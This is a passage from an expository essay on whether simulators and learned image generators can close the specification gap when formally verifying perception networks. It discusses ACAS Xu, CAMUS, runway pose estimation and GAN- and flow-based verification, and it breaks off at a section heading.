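# Whether simulators and generative models close the specification gap in machine perception or only move it

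## Why a perception requirement needs a description of its inputs

A perception system is software, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into statements about the scene around a machine. In a car's automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera delivers images, the perception system identifies what they contain, and a controller applies the brakes when a person is in the way. The natural safety requirement for this perception system is that it must detect every pedestrian.

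Formal verification is a strict way to check a requirement. It means a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a defined set. Chip designers use it routinely, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry noted in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017). For a neural network $f$, the statement to prove looks like this:

$$\forall x \in X:\ \Phi(f(x))$$

The statement to verify is that, for all inputs $x$ in the set $X$, the output $f(x)$ has the property $\Phi$. A verifier is a program that either proves this statement, finds a counterexample (an $x$ in $X$ for which the property fails), or runs out of time. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions, one that picks out the inputs ($X$) and one on the outputs ($\Phi$). Somebody has to write both down before the verifier can start, and nobody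 knows how to do that for a pedestrian detector. The perception specification gap is this lack of a mathematical definition of which sensor inputs fall under a concept such as "pedestrian".

### A network that reads distances and angles

The specification gap does not arise for the neural networks trained for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. To replace its lookup table of more than two gigabytes, engineers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and rounded time, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the option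 with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues wrote down ten requirements for these networks. One of them is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. In numbers, "straight ahead and closing" becomes

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

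where $\rho$ is the distance in feet, $\theta$ the direction of the intruder in radians, $\psi$ its heading relative to one's own (a value of $\pi$ would be exactly opposite), and the two $v$'s are speeds in feet per second. For every point in this box, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks to which the requirement applied, in just under eight hours of computation. For another of the ten requirements it found a violation instead.

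Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient, because the networks are continuous functions and a failure can lie between the tested points. Testing supports a statistical claim that failures are rarer than some rate when inputs are drawn in a particular way, whereas a proof supports a universal claim about every member of a set, which a single counterexample would refute. If engineers had drawn all 1.5 million encounters at random from real air traffic and seen no failure, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about two encounters in a million go wrong, but not that none does. Testing does, however, let engineers sample inputs without defining them. A test driver can photograph ten thousand pedestrians without defining mathematically what a pedestrian looks like.

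The ACAS Xu requirement was easy to write because the network's inputs are the quantities it refers to. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that such a network bypasses perception, because sensors and radio links have already supplied the intruder's distance and angle. The proof covers those reported values, and whoever tests the sensors has to check that an intruder reported at 1,600 feet is really that far away.

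### The two blanks

The relevant inputs to a camera network are harder to describe. VGGNet-16, a standard image classifier, takes 150,528 numbers as input, where an ACAS Xu network takes five. The count comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who ran the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers. The larger input makes the computation harder, but it doesn't prevent anyone from stating the requirement. The set of all possible images is easy to write down, since it is every list of 150,528 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly all of these images look like static. The requirement concerns the tiny fraction that show a street with a person in it, and nobody can define those mathematically.

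Girard-Satabin and colleagues put the difficulty into a formula with two question marks:

$$\forall x \in\ ?:\ \Phi_{?}(f(x))$$

The question mark after "$\in$" stands for the set of images, and the one attached to $\Phi$ stands for the right answer. To check whether the network has found all the pedestrians in $x$, one must know how many there are and where, but $x$ is only a grid of pixel values. Anyone who could compute the pedestrians' number and positions from the pixels without error would already have a perfect detector. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about telling dogs from cats. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, likewise hold that specifying the inputs by hand is no easier than programming the task directly.

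The right answer is also hard to state because an image does not always determine what is in the scene, and unlimited computing power would not change this. A photograph is of a pedestrian if a person stood in front of the lens, but a good enough cardboard figure can produce the same pixels. A property that mentions only $x$ and $f(x)$ therefore includes no true answer to compare the output with.

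Seshia and colleagues recommend something like specifying the behavior of the whole car instead of the detector. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from any object" is simple to write down, and it removes the need to define the correct output for each image. The verifier still needs a description of the possible images, because a proof about the whole car has to follow the loop from camera to brakes and back, accounting for what the camera might deliver at each position of the car. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, name this as the main obstacle in their field. Proofs for controllers that read exact positions and speeds have advanced a good deal, but the problem remains largely open for controllers that read images.

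### Small changes around one photograph

Researchers have nevertheless proved a great many things about image networks. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes nearly all of this work as following a "data as specification" paradigm. Take one photograph $x$, and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. The property goes by the name of local robustness, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this:

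$$\forall x':\ \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \operatorname{argmax} f(x') = \operatorname{argmax} f(x)$$

Here $\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The formula is fully specified, since $x$ is a file on a disk. But the right-hand side only compares the network's outputs with each other, so if the network misses the pedestrian in $x$, a proof of local robustness establishes that it also misses her in every neighbouring image.

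One repair is to start only from photographs that a person has labelled and the network gets right. The label then carries over to the neighbours, on the plausible assumption that shifting each pixel by one brightness level in 255 does not remove a pedestrian. This fills both blanks, but only for a small number of images. Geng and colleagues measured the coverage on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In every class, even the two most similar pictures differed by clearly more than 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 0.05 was the largest change used in the 2021 verification contest. When they took the verifiable neighbourhoods of the training images as the specification, these covered 0% of the test images, and pedestrians vary a good deal more than handwritten digits.

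The neighbourhoods have not grown much since. In the 2026 contest, several of the image problems allow pixel values to change by 1/255. One set of problems replaces pixel noise with physical movement of the camera, which is closer to what a car needs, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Verifiers do well within such limits, but too few of the problems are worth settling. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

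Checking many neighbourhoods still requires deciding which ones to check. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers would ideally like to know about all the "relevant" ones, but that this set has no formal characterization and people often estimate it from a test set. The set of images that the requirement should cover is therefore still missing. Global robustness requires that any two images in $X$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ get the same answer. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call this intractable to verify, and it also requires a definition of $X$. If $X$ is the set of all pixel grids, one can turn any picture into any other through a chain of steps no larger than $\varepsilon$. The answer has to stay the same along the whole chain, so only a network that gives the same answer to every image meets the requirement.

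Geng and colleagues instead let the trained network define the class. They recorded which neurons were active and which were inactive for nearly all training images of a digit, and used that pattern as the definition. For the digit 1, a verifier proved that the network gives the label 1 to every possible input with the pattern. Of the test images of a 1, 84% have the pattern, a real improvement on 0%. But because the definition comes from the network being tested, a meaningless scribble that triggers the pattern also counts as a 1, and the proof does not establish whether it should.

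### Describing scenes instead of images

The proposed substitute is to stop describing images and to describe scenes. Let $s$ be a list of scene parameters, the numbers that say what to depict: one pedestrian, 1.7 metres tall, twelve metres ahead, light rain. Let $S$ be the set of all such lists that one cares about, and let $g$ be a function that turns each list into an image. The requirement, in a form that Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed, becomes

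$$\forall s \in S:\ \Phi(s,\ f(g(s)))$$

and both blanks have something in them. The images are whatever $g$ produces from $S$. The right answer for each image is in $s$, because whoever placed the pedestrian at twelve metres knows that she is there.

The function $g$ is an input model, of which there are two main kinds. A simulator is a program in which people have specified how a scene produces an image, including shapes, materials, light sources and lens geometry. A learned generator is a neural network that has learned this relation from example images. Besides scene parameters, it usually takes latent variables, which are extra inputs that represent variation nobody has named. In one of the 2026 contest's problem sets, a generator turns a distance and four latent variables into a picture of a vehicle ahead. The verification problem then has five inputs, as many as with ACAS Xu.

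Let $R$ be the set of real camera images that the requirement is meant to cover, and $g(S)$ the set of images that $g$ can produce. A proof over $g(S)$ carries over to real roads if $g(S)$ contains all of $R$, with the correct scene parameters attached to each image, because whatever holds for every member of a set holds for every member of its subsets. The proof still carries over if $g(S)$ also contains images that no camera will ever take. A model that includes every real possibility and perhaps some impossible ones is an over-approximation, and Seshia and colleagues describe such models as normal practice in the traditional successes of formal verification, such as device drivers. The drawback is that the verifier can report failures on inputs that cannot occur. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they expect so many of these false alarms that verification becomes useless.

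The opposite error is more dangerous. If $g(S)$ lacks some of the images in $R$, the proof does not cover them, and the verifier's output does not show that they are missing.

### What "merely relocates" could mean

Akinwande and colleagues say that a guarantee of this kind holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. Showing that $g$ leaves out no pedestrian seems to require the same description of pedestrian images that nobody could write in the first place. This raises the question of whether an input model closes the perception specification gap or only relocates it. The claim that it only relocates the gap can mean three different things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

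The claim that simulators and generative models only move the specification gap can mean that they bring no gain at all, and that engineers learn nothing about the road from a proof about generated images. This is the harshest reading and the easiest to test, because a single defect found in generated images that recurs with a real camera counts against it. Akinwande and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which failures found in learned models of an environment did transfer to real systems. This is evidence that such models can expose real faults, but much weaker evidence that a proof of no faults transfers too.

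The proof may also have only moved the gap. It shows that this detector handles these generated images, but as much remains unproved as before. Instead of showing that the detector finds every pedestrian, engineers now need to show that the simulator depicts every pedestrian, which they cannot do either.

Moving the gap may make it smaller, or at least more manageable. ACAS Xu is a partial precedent. Its designers left perception to the sensors, and engineers can test a sensor that reports distance against a tape measure. An input model might offer similar advantages, because one $g$ can serve every detector that a company trains, and engineers can compare its images with recorded ones. How far this holds probably depends on the part of the image in question. Optics explains well how a lens distorts a figure at thirty metres, but there is no comparable theory of what people wear, carry or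 push when they cross a road.

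## Using a simulator to define the inputs

The formula that ranges over scenes instead of images comes from CAMUS ("Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators"), a framework by Girard-Satabin and colleagues at the French institutes CEA and Inria. They started from carmakers' existing practice of training and testing networks on simulated images. Test designers can put any hazard into a simulator, but they have to think of it first. The group's example is a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A proof over every setting of a simulator would include that combination of truck and weather even if nobody had thought of it.

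### Recovering the scene from the image

A realistic simulator might need thousands or millions of scene parameters. In CAMUS, the simulator $g$ turns a list $s$ of them into an image, a perception network $p$ turns the image into an estimate of $s$, and a reasoning module $r$ turns the estimate into a driving command. The requirement on perception is that $p$ undoes what $g$ did:

$$\forall s \in S:\ p(g(s)) = s$$

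Hardly any network will recover every parameter exactly, so the group also gives a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\forall s \in S:\ \lVert p(g(s)) - s \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is some measure of distance between two scenes. Engineers can also drop parameters that don't matter for driving, such as image noise or decoration, and require $p$ to recover only the number and positions of the pedestrians.

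The true answer is $s$ itself, so nobody has to label the images. A verifier can therefore compare the network's output with $s$ even for images that nobody renders.

There is a catch, because $p$ receives only the image. Suppose two scenes $s_1$ and $s_2$ produce the same image. The network gives one answer for both, and this answer has to lie within $\varepsilon$ of each, which is possible only if

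$$\lVert s_1 - s_2 \rVert \le 2\varepsilon$$

Girard-Satabin and colleagues remark that $g$ need not give every scene its own image once there is a tolerance. That is right as long as scenes that look alike are also close in this sense. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van breaks this condition, because the image is the same with or without her, but only one of the two scenes contains her. No network can meet the requirement on a set $S$ that contains both scenes. Engineers would have to exclude hidden pedestrians from $S$, and somebody would then have to decide how much of a person must be visible for her to count.

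### Why perception and driving are separate

Many developers train a single network to turn images directly into steering commands. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that this can be much more efficient, but they split the network because safety properties are harder to write down for a combined one. A combined network outputs a command, and whether that command is right depends on the traffic rules as well as the scene.

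After the split, engineers have to prove $p$ correct only once, and can reuse it with a different $r$ for each country's traffic law. The module $r$ is also easier to verify because it reads a list of meaningful quantities, much like the ACAS Xu networks. The two proofs can be combined only if $r$ tolerates the errors that $p$ may make, meaning that for every scene $s$ and every estimate $s'$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, the command $r(s')$ is safe in $s$. The group compares the split to the coding rules for safety-critical software, which forbid constructs such as unbounded loops to make programs easier to check.

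### The toy experiment

The 2019 version of the work describes an experiment without its results, which Girard-Satabin and colleagues reported in the 2020 conference version. The images are black-and-white squares of 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 pixels, and each white pixel is an obstacle. The "simulator" is a short Python script that draws obstacles from their number and locations. The lower half of the image is a danger zone. A small network with two hidden layers should output "change direction" if the zone contains at least one white pixel, and "no change" otherwise. The two properties to check are that the network never misses an obstacle in the zone and that it never raises a false alarm.

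To check them, the group wrote a tool, ONNX2SMT, that translates a trained network into a standard language for logical formulae. The tool writes each weight as an exact fraction and each neuron as an equation. They added by hand the constraints that every pixel is either 0 or 1 and that at least one pixel in the danger zone is 1. They then ran four general-purpose solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of formulae, for up to an hour per problem to look for an image on which the network misses the obstacle.

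| Image side | Z3 | CVC4 | Yices | Colibri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | timeout | unknown |
| 5 pixels | 30.2 s | 61.2 s | timeout | timeout |
| 7 pixels | 434 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Wherever the table gives a time, the solver proved that no such image exists. For the largest size, the group counts 19,650 possible images, the number of 7×7 images with at most three white pixels. The network had trained on 500 images. The formula allows any pattern of 49 black and white pixels, about 563 trillion images, so the proof covers far more images than the group counted.

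The published results leave out the property about false alarms, which matters because a network that always outputs "change direction" would also never miss an obstacle.

A more serious limitation is that the proof does not include the simulator. The group replaced $g$ with the condition that every pixel is 0 or 1, which was possible because an obstacle in this world is a white pixel. They acknowledge that such a simple problem does not need the split between perception and reasoning, since a formal definition of an obstacle already exists. The toy problem therefore has no perception specification gap to close. It does show that the translation works and that solving time rises quickly with image size, since going from 9 pixels to 49 made the fastest solver about ten thousand times slower.

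### What counts as a pedestrian

With a realistic simulator, the property to prove would concern what the group calls "a simulator that defines pedestrians as a certain pattern of pixels". A pedestrian is whatever $g$ draws when $s$ includes one. If the simulator's pedestrians all have two visible legs, the proof does not cover a woman in a floor-length coat.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues ask for simulated data that are both realistic and representative, and a simulator can meet either demand without the other. It might render photorealistic adults on dry roads and nothing else, or it might include wheelchairs, umbrellas and snow but render them all as cartoons. In both cases, the set $g(S)$ lacks some real images.

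The group does not turn either demand into a formal condition. Requiring $g$ to produce every possible image would be pointless, since most possible images are noise. It would be useful to require every plausible image, but the group concedes that the plausible images generally can't be characterised, and that if they could, the original problem would already be solved. The group also explains how to verify one network against several simulators, by requiring it to recover only the parameters that all of them share. The proof would then cover more images, but it would still not establish that the real ones are among them.

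### Putting a renderer inside a proof

Even a proof about a simulator's own images needs $g$ in a form that a verifier can process. ONNX2SMT translates $p$ and $r$, but its developers left $g$ and $S$ for future work, noting that the solver needs enough detail about the simulator's inner workings to use them. Engineers who can run a simulator but cannot write it as formulae can use samples from it to search chosen scenarios for failures, but not to prove that there are none.

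Many verifiers are built for networks that consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, a ReLU being a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such networks compute piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of flat pieces. Cameras do not fit this pattern. A point that lies a distance $X$ to the side and $Z$ ahead appears in the image at the horizontal position

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + u_0$$

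where $f$ is here the focal length and $u_0$ the centre of the image. The division by $Z$ is not piecewise linear. The camera then assigns the point to a whole pixel, so the image jumps instead of changing smoothly. The renderer also has to work out which surface is in front at each pixel, and the answer changes as the camera moves. A full rendering engine adds shadows, reflections and textures, and sometimes random sampling, for every one of a million or more pixels.

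One way around this is to compute bounds instead of exact images. An earlier method does this for scenes built out of triangles, computing the range of colours that each pixel can take over all camera positions in a region. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) extends this to Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs, and allows for uncertainty in the scene as well as in the camera's position and orientation. The resulting "interval image" contains every view from the region, but also many impossible ones, because it lets each pixel vary independently of its neighbours. Because of this over-approximation, a verifier can report failures that no possible view would cause.

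### Exact cameras for runways and road signs

The problem is easier when the scene is flat and its shape is already specified. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) modelled a runway as two parallel lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, seen by an ideal pinhole camera. To avoid dividing by depth, they described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines fall in the image, instead of by its position and pitch. The remaining task is to decide for each pixel whether a line crosses one of its four edges, which a ReLU network with hand-set weights can do exactly. They attached this network to the front of the landing controller so that an existing verifier could handle the two as one larger network.

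The camera part needs 68 neurons per pixel for each line. For the 16×16 images in the experiment, that makes about 35,000 neurons, while the controller's hidden layers have 256. An image of 640×480 pixels would need about 42 million. The experiment divided the approach into 4,096 small regions, and the verifier took an average of 76 seconds per reported region. The model does not include image noise.

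Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, moved from steering to estimating the aircraft's position, with error bounds derived from the camera geometry. The successor to that work has almost exactly the form of CAMUS. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry let $s$ be the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, relative to a flat target of known shape. Their $g$ draws the target in black and white, and $p$ is a trained network. They give this bound on its error:

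$$\max_{s \in S} \lVert s - p(g(s)) \rVert \le (\delta + \eta)(L_g L_p + 1) + e_{\max}$$

The network is tested on a grid of poses with spacing $\eta$, and $e_{\max}$ is the largest error on that grid. The constant $L_g$ limits how fast the image can change with the pose, and $L_p$ limits how fast the network's answer can change with the image. Every pose lies near a tested one, so its error cannot be much larger than the error there. The term $\delta$, the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image, accounts for look-alike scenes.

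For a slow-vehicle sign up to 1.5 metres away, tested at 1.58 million poses, the bound on the position error is 434 millimetres. For a scale model of runway markings seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away, it is 2,033 millimetres, which is too loose for landing. Nearly all of this comes from $e_{\max}$, so the network is the main limitation.

The proof also appears to have a hole. $L_g$ exists only if a small camera movement changes the image by a correspondingly small amount, but in a black-and-white image a pixel flips all at once, however small the movement. The paper sets $L_g$ to 1. Its tests on synthetic images could not have exposed the problem, because they used poses from the same grid. The check that no two poses share an image also covered only poses on the grid. Limiting how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses would probably repair the argument, though the bounds would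 change.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses no trained network. Its method divides the possible poses into boxes and computes, for each box, every pixel the target could light up. Given a camera image, it discards the boxes that could not have produced the image and narrows down the rest. The remaining poses must include the true one if the method's assumptions hold. They included it for all 100 synthetic images and for all 138 images of a road sign from a real event-based camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness and therefore picks out edges. On the unprocessed real images, the remaining set took up 5.5% of the volume of possible poses on average, and the computation took 3.4 seconds. The method assumes that the target is clearly visible and is the only object in the picture. It also assumes that noise affects a limited number of pixels (1%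 for the real images) and leaves the target's edges intact. The paper lists bad weather and deliberate tampering as cases in which the target may not be clearly visible.

Other researchers start from a photograph instead of a drawing. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3×3 matrix that depends on how the camera moved. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, used this relation to bound how each pixel of a real picture changes as the camera shifts or turns, without modelling paint or asphalt. They assume nothing blocks the view of the surface as the camera moves. For a network that judges whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of the test images against shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1 degree. The network may still be correct on the rest, because the pixel bounds also include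 images that no camera movement would produce. Each guarantee again applies only to a single photograph.

This work partly succeeds with objects that people make to a published drawing. Aviation authorities specify the length, width and spacing of runway stripes, so a mathematical definition of the target existed before anyone built a camera model. The camera model's geometry then maps this definition to pixels. The same geometry would work for a pedestrian, but there is no standard drawing of a pedestrian.

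### Residual assurance

Residual assurance is what a method still establishes about the real system once its unproved assumptions are stated. The CAMUS experiment proves that a small network never misses a white pixel in the lower half of a tiny black-and-white image, which has no bearing on any real camera. The method of Ladner and colleagues establishes where a real camera is, for flat targets of known shape and any image from the chosen range of poses, assuming, without proof, that the target is visible and alone and the noise stays within its limits. Neither proof covers pedestrians. If engineers could put a full driving simulator inside a proof, they would establish that the network finds every pedestrian the simulator can draw. Whether the network did the same on the road would still depend on how completely the simulator covers real images, and CAMUS offers no way to prove that it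 covers them all.

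## Using a learned image generator to define the inputs

A full driving simulator is too complicated to put inside a proof, and the camera models that do fit need a flat target with a published drawing. A learned image generator avoids both problems, because it doesn't need a drawing of a pedestrian and a verifier can process it the same way as the network under test.

### Two networks in a row

Most generators in this line of work are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, such as the distance to the car ahead, so a user can later request an image of a car at 20 metres. The label contains the scene parameters $s$, and the random numbers are the latent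 variables $z$.

The generator $g$ outputs an image and the perception network $f$ takes one as input, so engineers can connect them into one longer network, $h(s,z) = f(g(s,z))$, in which the image is just an intermediate layer. For a network that estimates a distance, the requirement becomes

$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall z \in Z:\ |f(g(s,z)) - s| \le \varepsilon$$

This is the CAMUS requirement with latent variables added. Both sets are simple ranges, for example 5 to 60 metres for the distance and −1 to 1 for each latent variable.

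Having fewer inputs also reduces the computation needed for the proof, because verifiers often divide the input range into cells and check each one separately. Halving each input's range gives 16 cells for four inputs, but about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for an image of only 128 pixels.

The generator can be half of an autoencoder instead of a GAN. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images into a few latent variables and rebuild them. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) connect the half that rebuilds images to a driving controller and let a verifier search the latent variables.

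An early version of the idea stopped short of proof. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, connected generators of handwritten digits to digit classifiers. With a separate generator $g_c$ for each digit $c$, they call a classifier $\delta$-correct if

$$P_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big(f(g_c(z)) = c\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

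that is, if it recognises a randomly generated $c$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. They estimate this probability by sampling, and 10,000 samples pin it down to about one percentage point. Eight classifiers that all scored above 99% on the usual test images scored between 93% and 98% on images from generators trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

They also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger collection and got about the same scores from both. They conclude that the choice of generator does not matter dramatically, as long as it is good and well trained. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because two halves of one collection are probably missing the same kinds of digit. The kind of training data did matter. With generators trained on unaltered digits, the same eight classifiers scored between 98% and nearly 100%.

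### From samples to a proof

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, replaced the sampling with a proof. They argue that it is "impossible" to specify mathematically, in a form a verifier could use, that a classifier recognises pedestrians correctly. They instead prove correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is their generator.

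Their test case is much simpler than a pedestrian. A network has to estimate a car's distance from a lane marking to within 25 centimetres. The two scene parameters are this distance and the angle between the car and the marking. Serrano and colleagues took 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, cropped them, turned them black and white and shrank them to 16×16 pixels. They then trained a generator with no latent variables to draw the image for any distance and angle.

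They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and ran a solver on each. It proved the requirement for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide the other 126. The run took 208 hours. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers can see where the network fails without looking at a picture. The failures clustered close to the marking at negative angles and about three metres away at positive ones, so engineers know where to collect more training images.

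Real lane markings are often worn, but a generator without latent variables draws only one image per scene, so it can't show different amounts of wear. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues erased part of the line in some training images and added a latent variable to represent the gap. Even with a tolerance of 50 centimetres and a smaller range of positions, the solver proved only 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

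They also had to restrict the training so that changing the latent variable did not change the viewpoint. This matters for every joined network because the verifier treats $s$ as the correct answer for the image $g(s,z)$. If $z$ also moves the line, the verifier compares the network's estimate with a wrong answer, and the proof does not reveal the mistake.

Ladner and colleagues describe contest problems meant to verify a generator that produces pictures of a vehicle at a given distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and its estimate must be close to the distance given to the generator. However, a failure could come from either network, and if both make the same mistake, the check passes.

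### Steering an aircraft along a runway

A distance estimate can be slightly wrong without causing an accident, so what matters in the end is where the vehicle goes. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proved a property of this kind for a small aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline in metres and the heading error $\theta$ in degrees. A fixed rule turns the estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ into a steering angle:

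$$\varphi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

The training data were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The group reduced the simulator's colour images from 200×360 pixels to 8×16 pixels in greyscale. The generator takes $p$, $\theta$ and two latent variables meant to represent what changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

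A standard GAN produced good images, but most verifiers need a simpler kind of network, so the group trained a smaller one to imitate it. Training the small network directly as a GAN led to mode collapse, and the network seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the dashes.

For the proof, they divided the positions and headings into 128×128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high. For each cell $c$, a verifier computed the smallest steering angle that the joined network can command anywhere in the cell, with any latent variables in $Z$:

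$$\varphi_{\min}(c) = \min_{(p,\theta) \in c,\ z \in Z}\ \big(-0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta\big)$$

It computed the largest angle, $\varphi_{\max}(c)$, in the same way. The equations of motion then limit where the aircraft can be one time step $\Delta t$ later:

$$p_{\min} + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_{\min} \ \le\ p' \ \le\ p_{\max} + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_{\max}$$

$$\theta_{\min} + \tfrac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\varphi_{\min} \ \le\ \theta' \ \le\ \theta_{\max} + \tfrac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\varphi_{\max}$$

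Here $v$ is the speed, and $L$ is the distance between the front and back wheels, also 5 metres. Every cell that overlaps this rectangle counts as a possible next cell.

The computation first marks all cells more than 10 metres from the centreline as failures, because they are off the runway. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeats this until there are no more cells to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway, whichever of the generator's images the controller receives. The unmarked cells include every position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small.

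A marked cell may be safe, because the rectangles are larger than they need to be. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and Katz and colleagues think it probably has no time to turn back.

They also traced the motion forwards from all cells within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline. The set of possible positions shrinks for 16 seconds to a small region around the middle of the runway and then stops changing, so the controller brings the aircraft to that region within 16 seconds and keeps it there.

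The proof allows the latent variables to take new values at every step, so it also covers runs in which the dashes appear and disappear in an order no real runway would produce. This over-approximation makes the proof harder, but the guarantee remains valid.

Katz and colleagues call the X-Plane images "true" images. When they ran the controller from nine starting positions on both these and generated images, the paths looked similar. But X-Plane is itself an input model, so the comparison tests only how well the generator imitates the simulator, and leaves open how closely the simulator matches a real airport. All the images come from one 200-metre stretch of a single runway, and the group left other weather and times of day to future work.

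### Which latent values to include

Somebody has to choose the set $Z$. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with latent variables between −1 and 1, but their first verification results showed that it often produced images with artefacts near the edge of this range. They cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the square that the two latent variables span. According to their recall measure, which finds the closest generated image to each training image, the generator still covered the training images almost as well. The cut seems reasonable, but people still decided which images look enough like a runway to count, a decision the generator was supposed to make unnecessary.

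Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to name each of 100 generated digits and rate its quality. The five correctly identified 96 of them, and the other four were "rubbish" or led to a wrong answer. All five called 63 near-perfect, and another 26 were at worst perturbed but clearly identifiable. Fijalkow and Gupta concluded that a classifier should get at least 89% of such images right, and 96% to match people.

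A proof over all latent values cannot allow for a few bad images in this way, as sampling can, because a single unrecognizable image that is supposed to be a 7 violates the requirement, even if the classifier is perfect.

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use a generator that assigns probabilities to its images. It is a flow, a network that can run in both directions: it turns each list of latent variables into one image, and each image back into one list. This makes it possible to compute a probability density for any image $x$:

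$$p(x) = p_Z\big(g^{-1}(x)\big)\ \left|\det \frac{\partial g^{-1}}{\partial x}\right|$$

where $p_Z$ is the density of the latent variables and the determinant measures how much $g^{-1}$ stretches space around $x$. A GAN offers no such formula.

In VeriFlow, the determinant is the same everywhere. The most probable images then come from the most probable latent variables, which form a ball around zero. The group chose a distribution for which the "ball" is

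$$|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_d| \le r$$

This shape has flat faces, so verifiers built for linear constraints can use it. The share of images to include determines the radius $r$. Engineers can choose the most typical 90% of images, for example, rather than a range that looks about right, and include the 90% figure in the statement they prove.

The group tried this on 10×10-pixel digits, searching for images that a classifier assigns to a given digit with low confidence. Without the flow, the solver returned noise. When they limited the search to the most typical 1% of 7s and 8s, it returned images that resemble those digits, which are more useful for improving the classifier. They also proved, within seconds, that classifiers recognise every image in part of the most typical 1% of zeros.

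However, a network that runs in both directions needs one latent variable per pixel, 100 here, so the verifier must handle that many inputs instead of a handful.

The probabilities are also less reliable than they look. With 100 latent variables, the ball for the most typical 1% has a radius of nearly 80. An ordinary sample spreads this total over all the variables, so any single variable almost never reaches 10. But the ball also includes corners where one variable is close to 80 and the others are zero. The flow was not trained on points like these, and solvers tend to return counterexamples from such extremes. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that the resulting images often fall outside the training distribution, even though they formally belong to the top 1%. A different distribution for the latent variables helped, but they consider the problem open.

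Even if the corners are well behaved, "typical" means typical of the training images. If few of those images show wheelchair users, a proof about the most typical 99% of images may not cover wheelchair users.

### Tighter proofs and larger images
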